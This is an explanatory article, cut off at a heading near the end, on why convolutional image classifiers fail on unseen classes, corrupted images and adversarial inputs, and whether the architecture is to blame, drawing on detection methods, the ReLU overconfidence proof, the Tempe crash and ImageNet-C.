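# Why convolutional image classifiers fail unexpectedly: unseen classes, changed conditions, adversarial perturbations, and whether the architecture is to blame

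## How a convolutional classifier reaches a confident answer

The layers of a convolutional neural network slide small learned filters over an image, using the same weights at every position. A convolutional classifier takes a photograph and returns one name from a fixed list, with a probability. Kunihiko Fukushima introduced an early relative, the neocognitron, in 1980, and convolutional networks dominated computer vision from about 2012 to 2020. These classifiers can score very well on photographs held back from training, but they also give wrong answers with high confidence, often where a person would have no trouble. This can happen when the object is of a kind not on the list, when fog or a different camera has changed the picture, or when somebody has deliberately altered the pixels by an amount too small to see.

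Researchers disagree about why convolutional classifiers fail unexpectedly. Some hold the architecture-inherent view, that the convolutional design itself causes the failures and no amount of training will fix them. Whether they are right depends on which step between the pixels and the answer goes wrong, so it helps to follow one image through every step.

### From pixels to class scores

A colour image of 32×32 pixels contains 3,072 numbers, because each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value. A filter is a smaller block of weights, say 5×5×3. The network places it over one corner of the image, multiplies each of the 75 weights by the number underneath, adds up the products plus a constant (the bias), and records the result. It then moves the filter one pixel along and repeats the calculation. Li, Adeli and colleagues (2025) work through this example in *Image Classification with CNNs*,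 a lecture from Stanford's computer vision course. The filter fits into 28 positions across and 28 down, so it produces a 28×28 grid of numbers, called a feature map, with high values where the image resembles the filter. Six filters produce six maps and need 456 learned numbers, including the biases, whereas connecting every input value to each of the 4,704 outputs would need more than 14 million.

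Each map then goes through an activation function, commonly the ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves the rest unchanged. Without it, a stack of convolutions would amount to a single linear operation, and extra layers would add nothing. The next layer slides its own filters over the maps from the layer before. The network learns these filters during training. In the first layer they often come to detect edges at particular angles and contrasting colours, and in deeper layers they tend to respond to larger structures such as eyes or letters.

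Two further operations, stride and pooling, shrink the maps. Stride is how far a window moves at each step. At a stride of two, the filter skips every other position, so the map comes out half as wide and half as high. Pooling also slides a window but has no weights to learn. Max pooling keeps the largest value in the window, and average pooling keeps the mean.

*Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) combined these parts in ResNet, a family of convolutional networks that later researchers often used as their baseline. Filters of 7×7 with a stride of two reduce a 224×224 image to maps of 112×112, and max pooling with a stride of two reduces those to 56×56. Further blocks of layers reduce the maps to 28×28, 14×14 and finally 7×7, while the number of maps grows from 64 to 512 in the 18-layer and 34-layer versions. Global average pooling then replaces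 each 7×7 map with its mean, which leaves 512 numbers as the final features. A last layer of weights turns these into 1,000 class scores.

Designers used averaging at the end to discard position because they wanted translation invariance, meaning that the output stays the same when the image content moves. Azulay and Weiss (2018), in *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?*, point out that a network with a stride of one throughout, followed by global pooling, would have this property exactly. ResNet's strides, which multiply to 32, make the output depend on position again through aliasing, the distortion from sampling a fine pattern on too coarse a grid.

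### Softmax, and why "none of these" is not an answer

Class scores can be any numbers, positive or negative. The softmax function turns them into probabilities: it raises e to the power of each score and divides by the total, so that class i gets

p(i) = exp(score i) / (exp(score 1) + … + exp(score k)).

Suppose the list has three classes, cat, truck and airplane, and a picture gets the scores 1, −2 and 3 (the numbers come from a worked example in UC Berkeley lecture slides). The exponentials are about 2.72, 0.14 and 20.09, and their sum is 22.94. Dividing each by the sum gives 0.118 for cat, 0.006 for truck and 0.876 for airplane. The classifier answers "airplane", and its confidence, the highest of the class probabilities, is 0.876.

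The three probabilities sum to one because the formula divides by their total. Lowering every score by ten, to −9, −12 and −7, leaves the probabilities unchanged because softmax depends only on the gaps between scores. A picture that matches nothing on the list can therefore get the same confidence as a typical picture of an airplane, if the gaps are the same. With three classes, confidence cannot fall below one third, whatever the picture shows. A classifier that must pick one of its training classes is called a closed-set classifier.

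Low confidence can still serve as a warning sign if unfamiliar images produce nearly equal scores, but the formula that converts scores into confidence does not ensure that they do. The formula also does not involve convolution.

### Training and testing

Training starts from random weights and a set of labelled images. For each image the network computes its probabilities, and the cross-entropy loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the true class. If the picture above really shows an airplane, the loss is 0.13. If it shows a cat, the loss is 2.13, and if it shows a truck, 5.13. Gradient descent repeatedly adjusts all the weights slightly to lower the loss. The loss approaches zero as the true class pulls ahead of the others but never reaches it, so training keeps pushing towards wider gaps, and therefore higher confidence, even on images that the network already classifies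 correctly. The loss has no term for images of classes outside the list. Practitioners also use data augmentation, which means training on altered copies of the images. He and colleagues, for example, cropped each image at random and mirrored some of them.

Most of the evidence in this field comes from two datasets. The version of ImageNet usually used to test classifiers has 1,000 classes, about 1.28 million training images, 50,000 validation images and 100,000 test images. To build it, Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues chose classes so that none contains another, collected photographs from Flickr and other search engines, and recruited people online to check them (*ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*, 2014). Each image has exactly one true label. The organisers keep the test labels private, so, according to *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favourite Dataset* (2024), researchers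 typically evaluate on the validation set instead. A combination of several ResNets won the 2015 competition with a top-5 error of 3.57%, which is the share of images whose true label was not among its five best guesses.

CIFAR-10 is much smaller, with 60,000 images of 32×32 pixels in ten classes, 50,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. Krizhevsky, in *The CIFAR-10 dataset*, notes that the classes do not overlap. "Automobile" covers sedans and SUVs, and "truck" covers only big trucks. Neither includes pickup trucks, so an image of one has no correct label in CIFAR-10.

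In both datasets, the test images come from the same source as the training images. CIFAR-10's test set contains 1,000 randomly selected images from each class, and ImageNet's organisers collected test photographs in much the same way as the training photographs. Most test images therefore resemble something in the training set, so a high score on them is only weak evidence that a classifier will do well on images from other sources.

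### The vision transformer

The main rival design does not use convolution. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) describes a network called the vision transformer, which cuts an image into square patches. A 224×224 image cut into patches of 16×16 pixels becomes a sequence of 196 patches. The network turns each patch into a vector, adds a learned code for its position, and passes the sequence through layers of attention, in which every patch draws information from every other patch according to learned weights. An extra vector in the sequence collects the information used for classification, and a final layer converts it into class scores. A vision transformer has to learn nearly all spatial relations from data, whereas convolutional networks have neighbourhood structure and shared filters built into every layer. When trained on ImageNet alone, without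 strong regularisation (measures against overfitting), it scored a few percentage points below ResNets of similar size. After pre-training on 303 million images, the largest version reached 88.55% accuracy on ImageNet, against 87.54% for a large ResNet pre-trained on the same collection. Both designs end in class scores, so both are limited to a fixed list of answers.

### Three kinds of failure

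When an object belongs to a class missing from the training labels, every answer the classifier can give is wrong. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) calls this semantic shift and gives the example of a network trained only on cats and dogs that receives an image of an airplane. Under changed conditions, which the paper calls covariate shift, the right label is still available, but noise, blur, fog, or a cartoon in place of a photograph makes the image unlike the training data. Both kinds of input are out-of-distribution, meaning they come from a different source than the training data, but the classifier should abstain on the airplane and still answer "cat" for a cat in fog.

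An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an image that an attacker has chosen, by optimisation, to make a classifier give the wrong answer. Unlike fog, it is designed to exploit the network's weaknesses. The object can belong to one of the classifier's classes, the photograph can come from the usual source, and a person may see no difference.

A remedy for one kind of failure does not necessarily help with another. *Open-set Adversarial Defense* (2020) reports that methods for recognising unseen classes fail on adversarial images, and that defences against adversarial images fail to recognise unseen classes. There may be no single explanation for why convolutional networks fail.

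### What "inherent" can mean

Claims that the fault is built in are easy to find. *Inspect, Understand, Overcome* (Houben, Abrecht and colleagues, 2021), a survey of safety methods, lists "numerous model-inherent shortcomings" that range from poor generalisation to trouble with malicious inputs. The survey, written by researchers from carmakers, their suppliers and German research institutes, is describing deep networks in general, not convolutional ones in particular. Most of it catalogues ways to reduce these problems, including retraining, so "inherent" can hardly be meant as "incurable".

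Robinson and Graham (2015), in *Confusing Deep Convolution Networks by Relabelling*, come closer to the full claim. They took ten images from each ImageNet class and tried to shift each image to each of the 999 other labels, limiting the distortion so that the altered image still looked like the original. They report success for 98.7% of the pairs of classes. They conclude that current optimisation methods, "network architectures or indeed both are fundamentally insufficient" to resist such changes, and suggest that the information in ImageNet is insufficient too. The experiment can't show which of these three is responsible, because both of the networks they attacked, AlexNet and GoogLeNet, are convolutional and were trained on ImageNet.

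It is worth pulling the suspects apart, because each gives the architecture-inherent view a different strength.

The convolution claim is that convolution, pooling and stride cause the failures. Azulay and Weiss make the clearest case for it. They argue that the architecture does not follow the sampling theorem, which states how densely a signal must be sampled to preserve it, and that the network therefore loses translation invariance. But they also partly blame training, because augmentation taught their networks invariance only for images much like the training set. Mouton, Myburgh and Davel (2021), in *Stride and Translation Invariance in CNNs*, add that stride can greatly improve invariance when neighbouring pixels are similar enough.

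The discrimination claim is broader because it covers every network that learns only to tell classes apart. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014), in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, evolved patterns that no person would recognise but that convolutional networks labelled with 99.99% confidence. Their leading explanation is that a discriminative model, one that learns the probability of a label given an image, divides up the whole space of possible images. The region it labels "starfish" may be vastly larger than the region that real starfish photographs occupy, and an image deep inside it gets high confidence however odd it looks. This argument does not depend on convolutional filters. Li, Lu and colleagues similarly reason that the cat-and-dog network may have learned nothing that would distinguish an airplane from a cat or dog. For adversarial images, *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026)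 likewise points to the "inherent geometry of models" across architectures.

The last claim, the data claim, is that the training images and the objective are at fault. *On the Limitation of Convolutional Neural Networks in Recognizing Negative Images* (2017) treats reliance on training data to cover every novelty as "a fundamental limit" for machine learning systems in real use. Despite the paper's title, this is hardly a claim about convolution. It also overlaps with the discrimination claim, since telling classes apart is itself a training objective. In practice, the two claims lead to different remedies: better images and a better loss for the data claim, and a model that learns something beyond class boundaries for the discrimination claim.

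### Three tests

One of the three kinds of evidence on these claims is a proof about the architecture. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (Daniely and Mehalel, 2026) proves that, under mild conditions, a very small change to the input is enough to flip the decision of a convolutional network with random weights. The proof is conclusive within its assumptions, but networks have random weights only before training, and other researchers had already proved similar results for fully connected networks, which don't use convolution. A proof can count against convolution in particular only if it relies on a property unique to convolution.

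Another test changes the architecture and keeps the training fixed. One can replace convolution with attention, or with capsule networks, which pass small vectors between layers instead of single numbers. If the convolution claim is right about some failure, that failure should then disappear. If it persists in a transformer, one of the broader claims is more likely to be right. One can also remove a single component. *Pooling is neither necessary nor sufficient for appropriate deformation stability in CNNs* (2018) compares networks with and without pooling. Before training, the networks without pooling were sensitive to small image deformations. After training, both kinds showed a similar pattern of stability from layer to layer, so here learning made up for the lack of pooling.

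The remaining test is to train the same architecture differently. Nguyen and colleagues added a 1,001st class to AlexNet for fooling images, filled it with 9,000 of them, and retrained the network. When they evolved new images against the retrained network, its median confidence in them was 11.7%, down from 88.1%. They tried the same method on LeNet, a small convolutional network for handwritten digits, but after 15 rounds of retraining they could still produce unrecognisable images that it labelled with 99.99% confidence. The AlexNet result carries more weight, because one successful retraining is enough to show that a failure is not inherent in the architecture, and some other training might still work on LeNet.

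It is hard to keep training fixed when comparing architectures. If a vision transformer has learned from 303 million images and a ResNet from 1.28 million, a gap in robustness between them could come from the architecture or the training.

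## Unseen classes: a classifier of cats, trucks and airplanes is shown a dog

Li and colleagues trained a ResNet-18, the 18-layer version of ResNet, on three of the ten CIFAR-10 classes: airplanes, cats and trucks. It correctly classified about 95% of images from those classes. They then gave it pictures of dogs, for which it had no label, to test whether a detector, a second calculation run on the network's internal numbers, could at least flag the dogs as unfamiliar.

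The detector used the network's features, the numbers it computes just before the class scores, and a measure called the Mahalanobis distance. To set it up, one averages the features of the training images in each class, which gives three centres, and records how widely the features vary around them. For a new image with features z, the detector computes

s = −min over classes c of (z − μ(c)) Σ⁻¹ (z − μ(c))ᵀ,

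where μ(c) is the centre of class c and Σ is the covariance matrix, the record of how the features vary. Dividing by the variation matters. In a direction where training images typically stray by 1 from their centre, a deviation of 5 adds 25 to the squared distance. Where they typically stray by 10, the same deviation adds only 0.25. A very negative s means that even the nearest class is far away, and the detector flags the image as unknown.

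How well this works depends on the threshold for "far", so researchers usually report a figure that covers all thresholds. The ROC curve plots the share of known images that the detector accepts against the share of unknown images that it wrongly accepts, as the threshold moves from strict to lenient. The area under this curve, called the AUROC, equals the chance that a randomly chosen known image gets a higher familiarity score than a randomly chosen unknown one. If two cats score 0.9 and 0.6 and two dogs score 0.7 and 0.2, the cat scores higher in three of the four pairings, so the AUROC is 0.75. Perfect separation gives an AUROC of 1, and random scoring gives about 0.5.

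For the dogs, the AUROC was 0.537. When Li and colleagues plotted the features, the dogs lay almost entirely on top of the cats.

To tell a cat from an airplane or a truck, a network can rely on fur, ears or legs, and dogs have all of these. Features that separate cats from dogs would not have lowered the loss on any training image, so nothing in training favored them. A ResNet can learn such features when cats and dogs are both among its training classes. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) reports a test error of 8.87% for a ResNet trained on all ten CIFAR-10 classes. Cats and dogs make up a fifth of the test images, so a network that guessed between the two would have an error of at least 10%. The dog experiment therefore supports the discrimination claim, that a network trained only to tell classes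 apart learns only features that help with that task.

### The same test on ImageNet

A classifier with only three classes is easy to fool, and a network that has to separate 1,000 classes needs far richer features. Li and colleagues repeated the study with four networks trained on ImageNet: the convolutional ResNet-18 and ResNet-50, and two vision transformers, ViT-S/16 and the larger ViT-B/16. The unknown images came from ImageNet-OOD, which contains photographs from the wider ImageNet collection whose subjects fall outside the 1,000 classes; Textures, which contains patterns such as stripes; and iNaturalist, which contains photographs of wild species.

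For each network and image collection, Li and colleagues trained an "oracle", a linear classifier that learns to separate known from unknown images using the features of both. They then tested it on images held out from training. A real detector can't be trained this way, because it would need examples of the unknown classes beforehand. On the harder collections, even the oracle could not cleanly separate known from unknown images, whether the features came from transformers or ResNets. They call the remaining gap, one minus the oracle's AUROC, irreducible because the features of some unknown images coincide with those of known ones. "Irreducible" is a little strong, since the oracle can only draw a flat boundary and a curved one might separate more, but the oracle still had far more information than any detector in use.

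Real detectors did worse than the oracle, and much of the shortfall came from irrelevant features. A network computes hundreds of features, and most are useless for spotting a given kind of unknown image, but the Mahalanobis distance includes them all. Li and colleagues applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which data vary most, to the features of known and unknown images together. They kept the best-performing set of 32, 64, 128 or 256 directions. This raised the AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average, and for the transformers it closed nearly all of the reducible gap to the oracle.

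One can only choose those directions after seeing the unknown images, and the choice doesn't carry over to other datasets. In ViT-S/16, the 32 directions that worked best for ImageNet-OOD made the detector worse on Textures and iNaturalist. Two refinements of the method, Relative Mahalanobis and ViM, use only the known images to discount useless directions, but they brought little or no improvement on the transformers.

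### Confidence as a detector

A simpler detector uses only the network's confidence, not its features, and rejects an image when that confidence falls below a threshold. Dan Hendrycks and Kevin Gimpel proposed this maximum-softmax method as a baseline in 2016. Li and colleagues report that it still tends to match far more elaborate methods.

A confidence threshold fails to reject unseen classes when the network assigns them high confidence. A LeNet-5 trained to tell automobiles from trucks classified dogs as trucks, and its confidence scores for the dogs entirely overlapped those for real trucks, so no threshold could separate the two groups. Striped patterns from the Textures dataset had the same effect on ImageNet networks.

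Low confidence is also misleading, because a classifier can be unsure about images of classes it knows. Many ImageNet photographs show several objects, so more than one label would be reasonable, and networks are rightly unsure which to give. When Li and colleagues tried to separate these photographs from ImageNet-OOD by confidence, the AUROC was only about 0.6. A low maximum probability can mean that an image fits several known classes, such as desk and computer, or that it fits none.

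They also tested 14 ImageNet networks with the threshold set to accept 95% of known images. On average, the networks also accepted 66.5% of the unknown images. On ImageNet-OOD, the convolutional ResNet-50 accepted 77.4% and the transformer ViT-S/16 accepted 79.7%. On Textures, the figures were 66.2% and 67.2%. The two networks learned the same classes from the same images, though perhaps not with the same training recipe, and replacing convolution with attention made almost no difference.

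### Attempts at repair

Outlier exposure addresses the lack of unknown objects in training by adding a second set of images and penalising the network unless it spreads its probability evenly over all classes on them. Li and colleagues tried this with a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. Detection improved on most of their tests with unseen classes, though not on handwritten digits, which look unlike the outliers used in training. But the network also became less accurate on its own classes, and its accuracy fell by more than 10% under changed conditions such as noise or blur. The training had lowered its confidence on a broad range of images, including some it should still have classified. This is one network with one set of outliers, so the loss of accuracy may well differ elsewhere.

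One can also add an explicit "none of these" class, as Nguyen and colleagues did with their fooling images. Li and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "other". It classified bottles and cans as "other" because they resemble cups, but misclassified hamsters and mice, which resemble porcupines more.

Another approach is to train an ensemble of networks from different random starting points and treat disagreement between them as a warning. Li and colleagues object that this measures doubt about which network is right, which shrinks as training data accumulate. With unlimited pictures of cats, trucks and airplanes, the networks would all agree, even when shown a dog. To illustrate this, they put a Bayesian final layer, which keeps a range of plausible weights instead of a single set, on top of fixed ResNet-18 features.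 Detection got worse as they added training data. The argument holds in the limit of unlimited data, but a real ensemble might support it less strongly than this experiment does. All the plausible classifiers in the experiment shared the same features, while separately trained networks could learn different ones and disagree about a dog for longer.

Scale helps more, because larger networks trained on more varied images learn more features, and some of these happen to separate unknown objects from known ones. The largest model in the study was ViT-G/14 DINOv2, a vision transformer trained on internet-scale data. With this model, the confidence test let through 56.2% of ImageNet-OOD images, and the oracle error was still over 5%. Some other networks improved suddenly on ImageNet-OOD after pre-training on the wider ImageNet collection, but the ImageNet-OOD images come from that collection,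 so these networks had already seen the supposedly unknown classes.

The remaining approach is to model what the known images look like, instead of relying on class boundaries, and treat improbable images as unknown. However, an improbable image can still belong to a known class. Suppose known objects have values spread around 0 and unknown ones have values spread equally widely around 2. A perfect model of the known objects gives −1.5 and 1.5 the same probability, although 1.5 is much more likely to come from an unknown object and −1.5 from a known one. Li and colleagues also tested a Diffusion Transformer, an image generator trained on ImageNet. It did very poorly at detecting images from the Textures dataset as unknown, and could often reconstruct those patterns accurately from noisy versions without having trained on them.

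Li and colleagues conclude that using such classifiers to detect unknown inputs is "fundamentally flawed". Their evidence more firmly supports the narrower claim that no detector trained only on known classes is guaranteed to catch unknown ones, because it may lack the features needed to tell them apart. How often those features are missing depends on the classes and the training data. Li and colleagues themselves recommend broad pre-training when a supervised classifier has to be used.

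### Open space and OpenMax

Researchers had described the problem before deep networks became the standard image classifiers. *Toward Open Set Recognition* (Scheirer, Rocha and colleagues, 2013) studied support vector machines, which separate classes with a plane. If dogs are on one side of the plane and frogs and birds are on the other, the classifier labels everything on the dog side "dog", even a raccoon that lies far from any dog in the training set.

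They called the area far from all training examples open space, and defined the open space risk of a classifier f as

R(f) = ∫ f(x) dx over open space ÷ ∫ f(x) dx over the whole region considered.

Here f(x) is 1 where the classifier assigns the label and 0 elsewhere. If nine tenths of the volume labelled "dog" lies far from any training example, the risk is 0.9. The proposed remedy, the 1-vs-set machine, adds a second plane so that the region labelled "dog" is a slab between the two planes, and adjusts both planes to balance this risk against errors on the training data.

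They also proposed a measure of how open a task is:

openness = 1 − √(2 × training classes ÷ (test classes + target classes)).

For a classifier trained on three classes and tested on those three plus dogs, openness is 1 − √(6/7), or about 7%. If the test includes all ten CIFAR-10 classes, openness rises to 32%. By this measure the dog experiment was a mild case, yet the detector did little better than chance. It did poorly because the new class closely resembled an old one, which the formula does not take into account.

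The fooling images of Nguyen and colleagues showed that a convolutional network can assign its classes to large regions of open space, far from any training image. Their evolutionary search kept the image with the highest confidence so far for each class. At each step it picked one of these images at random, altered it, and ran the network on the result. If the altered image scored higher for any class than the image kept for that class, it replaced that image. One version of the search changed pixels independently and produced images resembling television static. The other generated images from a formula that tends to produce symmetry and repetition.

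Within 50 generations, the search had found images of static that LeNet labelled as each of the ten digits with at least 99.99% confidence. AlexNet was harder to fool with static. After 20,000 generations the median confidence was 21.59%, although 45 of the 1,000 classes had an image above 99%. Patterned images reached a median of 88.11% in 5,000 generations. They often contained a recognisable fragment of the class, such as red stitching on white for "baseball". When Nguyen and colleagues removed some of the repeated fragments, confidence usually fell a little, so the extra copies had raised the network's confidence. The same image could also fool two networks of different designs, which suggests that the networks had learned similar shortcuts from the same data. Both designs were convolutional, however, so the finding doesn't rule out convolution as a cause.

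Bendale and Boult (2015), in *Towards Open Set Deep Networks*, tried to limit open space in such a network by replacing softmax with a method called OpenMax. It needs no retraining:

1. For each class, take the training images that the network classifies correctly and average their full lists of class scores. A typical hammerhead shark, for example, also scores fairly high on other sharks and low on baseballs.
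2. Measure how far each of these images lies from its class average, and fit a Weibull distribution, a curve suited to extreme values, to the largest distances.
3. For a new image, take the ten highest-scoring classes and use the fitted curves to estimate how abnormal its distance from each class average is.
4. Lower each of those scores according to how abnormal the distance is, with the strongest correction for the top class, and give the amount removed to a new class, "unknown".
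5. Apply softmax to all the scores, including the new one. Reject the image if "unknown" wins or if the highest probability is below a threshold.

Suppose a picture scores 6 for cat, 2 for airplane and 1 for truck. Softmax gives cat a probability of 0.98. OpenMax lowers the cat score if the list of scores is very unlike a typical cat's. If it lowers the score to 1.8, it moves the other 4.2 to an "unknown" class, which then has the highest probability, 0.80.

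Bendale and Boult tested OpenMax on AlexNet with 50,000 ordinary validation images, 15,000 images from ImageNet classes that AlexNet had not learned, and 15,000 of the fooling images. OpenMax handled 3,450 more images correctly than softmax with the best threshold (4.3% of the 80,000 images) and 9,847 more than the unmodified network (12.3%). Fooling images were especially easy to reject, because the search that produced them had raised one class score without giving related classes the scores that normally go with it.

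Bendale and Boult also proved that OpenMax limits open space risk, but their proof measures distance between lists of class scores, not between images. If a network gives a dog the same features as a cat, the two also get the same class scores, and the dog falls in the middle of the region that OpenMax accepts. Bendale and Boult acknowledge a similar limitation: the method is unlikely to reject an unknown class that varies only slightly from a known one, such as another kind of shark. In a later survey, *Learning and the Unknown*, Boult et al. summarized the wider problem as "uncertain is not unknown" and judged existing techniques insufficient, especially for deep networks. So at least one designer of these methods had reached a view similar to that of Li and colleagues before they published theirs. But Boult and his co-authors still regard formal limits on open space as progress, while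 Li and colleagues think the detectors are designed to answer the wrong question.

### Confidence far from the training data

Hein and colleagues proved a result that seems to favour the view that the architecture is to blame. If a network uses ReLU, the function that turns negative numbers into zero, multiplying every value of an input by a large enough number will bring the network's confidence in some class as close to 100% as one likes.

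The proof relies on ReLU networks being piecewise linear. Convolutions, fully connected layers and average pooling are linear apart from added constants, and ReLU and max pooling only switch between linear pieces. The network therefore divides the input space into finitely many regions, and within each region every class score is a weighted sum of the input values plus a constant. Multiplying an input x by a growing number α moves it outwards along a straight line. The regions are convex, so a straight line that leaves one cannot return to it. Since there are finitely many regions, the line must eventually enter one and stay there. From then on, the gap between the top class's score and any other class's score equals α times a fixed positive number, plus a constant, so it grows without limit.

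Take two classes whose scores differ by 1, and ignore the constant. Softmax depends only on the gap:

| Input multiplied by | Gap between scores | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.731 |
| 5 | 5 | 0.993 |
| 10 | 10 | 0.99995 |

The theorem holds for almost every direction, provided that no two classes have identical weights within a region, which is almost always true of a trained network. Rescaling the softmax output afterwards can't prevent the effect, because the gap eventually outgrows any fixed scale.

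Hein and colleagues call high confidence far from the training data "an inherent problem of the neural network architecture". By this they mean any network that computes a piecewise linear function. Their derivation uses fully connected layers, with convolution as a special case, and doesn't depend on small filters or shared weights. Their counterexample, a radial basis function network, also suggests that piecewise linearity is the cause. In that network, each class score is a sum of bumps centred on the training examples. Far from all the examples, the bumps fade to nothing, the scores become equal, and with three classes confidence approaches one third.

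The theorem doesn't directly apply to photographs, because pixel values have a maximum and can't be multiplied indefinitely. Hein and colleagues checked how much this matters by scaling up random noise until their CIFAR-10 network reached 99.9% confidence. The median multiplier was 8.1. When they then cut the values back to the permitted range, the network still assigned more than 95% confidence to 99.9% of the resulting images. This experiment, rather than the theorem, shows that the network was also overconfident on valid images.

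Training could largely remove this overconfidence. Hein and colleagues added noise images to the training set, altered each one by optimisation to make the network as confident as possible, and penalised that confidence. Afterwards the network was more than 95% confident on only 3.4% of the scaled and cut-back images, and its test error on CIFAR-10 fell slightly, to 8.44%. Its average confidence on photographs of house numbers fell from 0.80 to 0.26, but on CIFAR-100, which contains photographs of other everyday objects and animals, it stayed at 0.76.

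Training on noise makes a network less confident about images that look nothing like its training data, which limits its use for images such as hamsters, which look a good deal like cats. The theorem has the same limitation as an explanation. It describes inputs far from the training data, whereas the classifier in the three-class experiment failed on dogs because their features were so close to those of cats. The theorem also doesn't cover vision transformers, because attention is not piecewise linear, yet ViT-S/16 failed to reject about as many unknown images as ResNet-50.

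### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car from Uber's self-driving division struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself, with an operator on board to supervise. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed what the system had recorded. These are the labels and predictions given in NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019):

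| Seconds before impact | Label | Sensor | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Radar | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Lidar | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Lidar | Stationary, then along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and other, alternating | Lidar | Stationary or along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Lidar | Stationary, then along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Lidar | Stationary, partly in the car's way |
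| 1.2 | Bicycle | Lidar | In the car's way |

The system had a "pedestrian" label but never applied it to her, so this was not strictly an unseen class. The system was also not a closed-set classifier, since it could label an unknown object "other" and did so repeatedly. That label was of little use because the software treated an "other" object as stationary and ignored it unless it was already in the car's path. Whenever the label changed, the software also discarded the object's earlier positions, so it kept losing the evidence that she was moving across the road. Its designers had not accounted for people crossing away from a crosswalk, although Uber's operators reported encountering them from time to time.

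The system recognised the danger 1.2 seconds before impact, then delayed braking for one second. Uber had built in this delay to avoid sudden stops for false alarms. The car hit her at 39 miles per hour.

The system combined cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. In the record, all the changing labels are attributed to radar or lidar rather than a camera, so the crash is poor evidence about image classifiers of any design. The NTSB names the probable cause as the operator's failure to watch the road because she was looking at her phone. It lists Uber's inadequate assessment of safety risks among the contributing factors and does not blame convolution.

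Uber later changed the software so that it kept an object's earlier positions when the label changed, and allowed for pedestrians crossing anywhere. It then ran the new version on the sensor data from the crash. According to NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, Uber said the new version identified the woman as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact and would have started braking more than 4 seconds before it. The new version also contained other changes, so it is unclear from the replay how much of the improvement came from better labels and how much from using them better.

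## Changed conditions: noise, fog and unusual photographs

Fog can reduce a photograph's contrast, a camera can add noise in poor light, and a chair may lie on its side in a bathroom. The correct label is still one of those the classifier can choose, so researchers can measure how well it handles these conditions by counting its errors.

### ImageNet-C

The best-known test of this kind is ImageNet-C. To build it, Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, took the ImageNet validation images and damaged each one by computer in 15 ways:

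- **Noise:** Gaussian noise, as in low light; shot noise, from the discrete nature of light; and impulse noise, from bit errors.
- **Blur:** defocus, frosted glass, camera motion and zoom.
- **Weather:** snow, frost, fog and changes in brightness.
- **Digital:** changes in contrast, elastic stretching, pixelation and JPEG compression.

Each corruption has five levels of severity, which gives 75 damaged versions of every image and 3.75 million images in all. These images are for testing only, because a network trained on the same corruptions would look more robust than it is. Hendrycks and Dietterich supply four extra corruptions for researchers who need to tune their methods.

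Some corruptions are harder than others, so the score compares each network with AlexNet, the convolutional network from 2012. For a corruption c, the corruption error is

CE(c) = sum of the network's error rates at the five severities ÷ sum of AlexNet's error rates at the same five.

The average over all 15 corruptions is the mean corruption error, or mCE, and lower is better. Suppose two networks have these error rates in fog (the numbers are invented):

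| | No fog | Severity 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Sum of 1 to 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New network | 24% | 34% | 40% | 48% | 56% | 72% | 250 |
| AlexNet | 44% | 56% | 62% | 70% | 78% | 84% | 350 |

The new network's corruption error is 250/350, or 71%, but it also made fewer errors than AlexNet without fog. A second score, the relative corruption error, accounts for this by subtracting each network's error on clean images at each severity. That leaves 250 − 5 × 24 = 130 for the new network and 350 − 5 × 44 = 130 for AlexNet, a ratio of 100%, which means that fog added as many errors to the new network as to AlexNet.

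Hendrycks and Dietterich found much the same with real networks. These are some of their 2019 results, all for convolutional networks trained only on clean ImageNet images:

| Network | Error on clean images | mCE | Relative mCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 43.5% | 100% | 100% |
| ResNet-50 | 23.9% | 76.7% | 105.0% |
| DenseNet-121 | 25.6% | 73.4% | 92.8% |
| ResNeXt-50 | 22.9% | 68.2% | 88.6% |
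| ResNeXt-101 | 21.0% | 62.2% | 80.1% |

ResNet-50 made far fewer errors than AlexNet, but it lost slightly more accuracy when images were corrupted. ResNeXt-50, which splits its convolutions into parallel groups, was only one percentage point more accurate than ResNet-50 on clean images, yet its mCE was 8.5 points lower. These networks all use convolution and learned from the same images, so convolution alone doesn't determine how much accuracy a network loses.

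More recent results use a different score. Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, report the share of a network's correct answers that it loses when the images change. They estimated this share from overall accuracy, and included the four extra corruptions. The figures can't be converted into mCE, but ResNet-50 provides a common reference point:

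| Network | Design | Training images | Lost at severity 1 | Lost at severity 5 | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Convolutional | 1.2 million | 16.4% | 65.4% | 39.3% |
| ViT-L/16 | Transformer | 14 million | 7.7% | 41.3% | 21.3% |
| ConvNeXt-L | Convolutional | 14 million | 8.2% | 35.5% | 19.9% |
| DINOv2-G | Transformer | 142 million | 3.3% | 19.0% | 9.6% |

At the highest severity, ResNet-50 still classified about 28% of images correctly and DINOv2-G about 70%. ConvNeXt, a convolutional design from 2022, lost on average about half as much accuracy as ResNet-50 and slightly less than the transformer trained on the same collections.

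### Reduced visibility on the road

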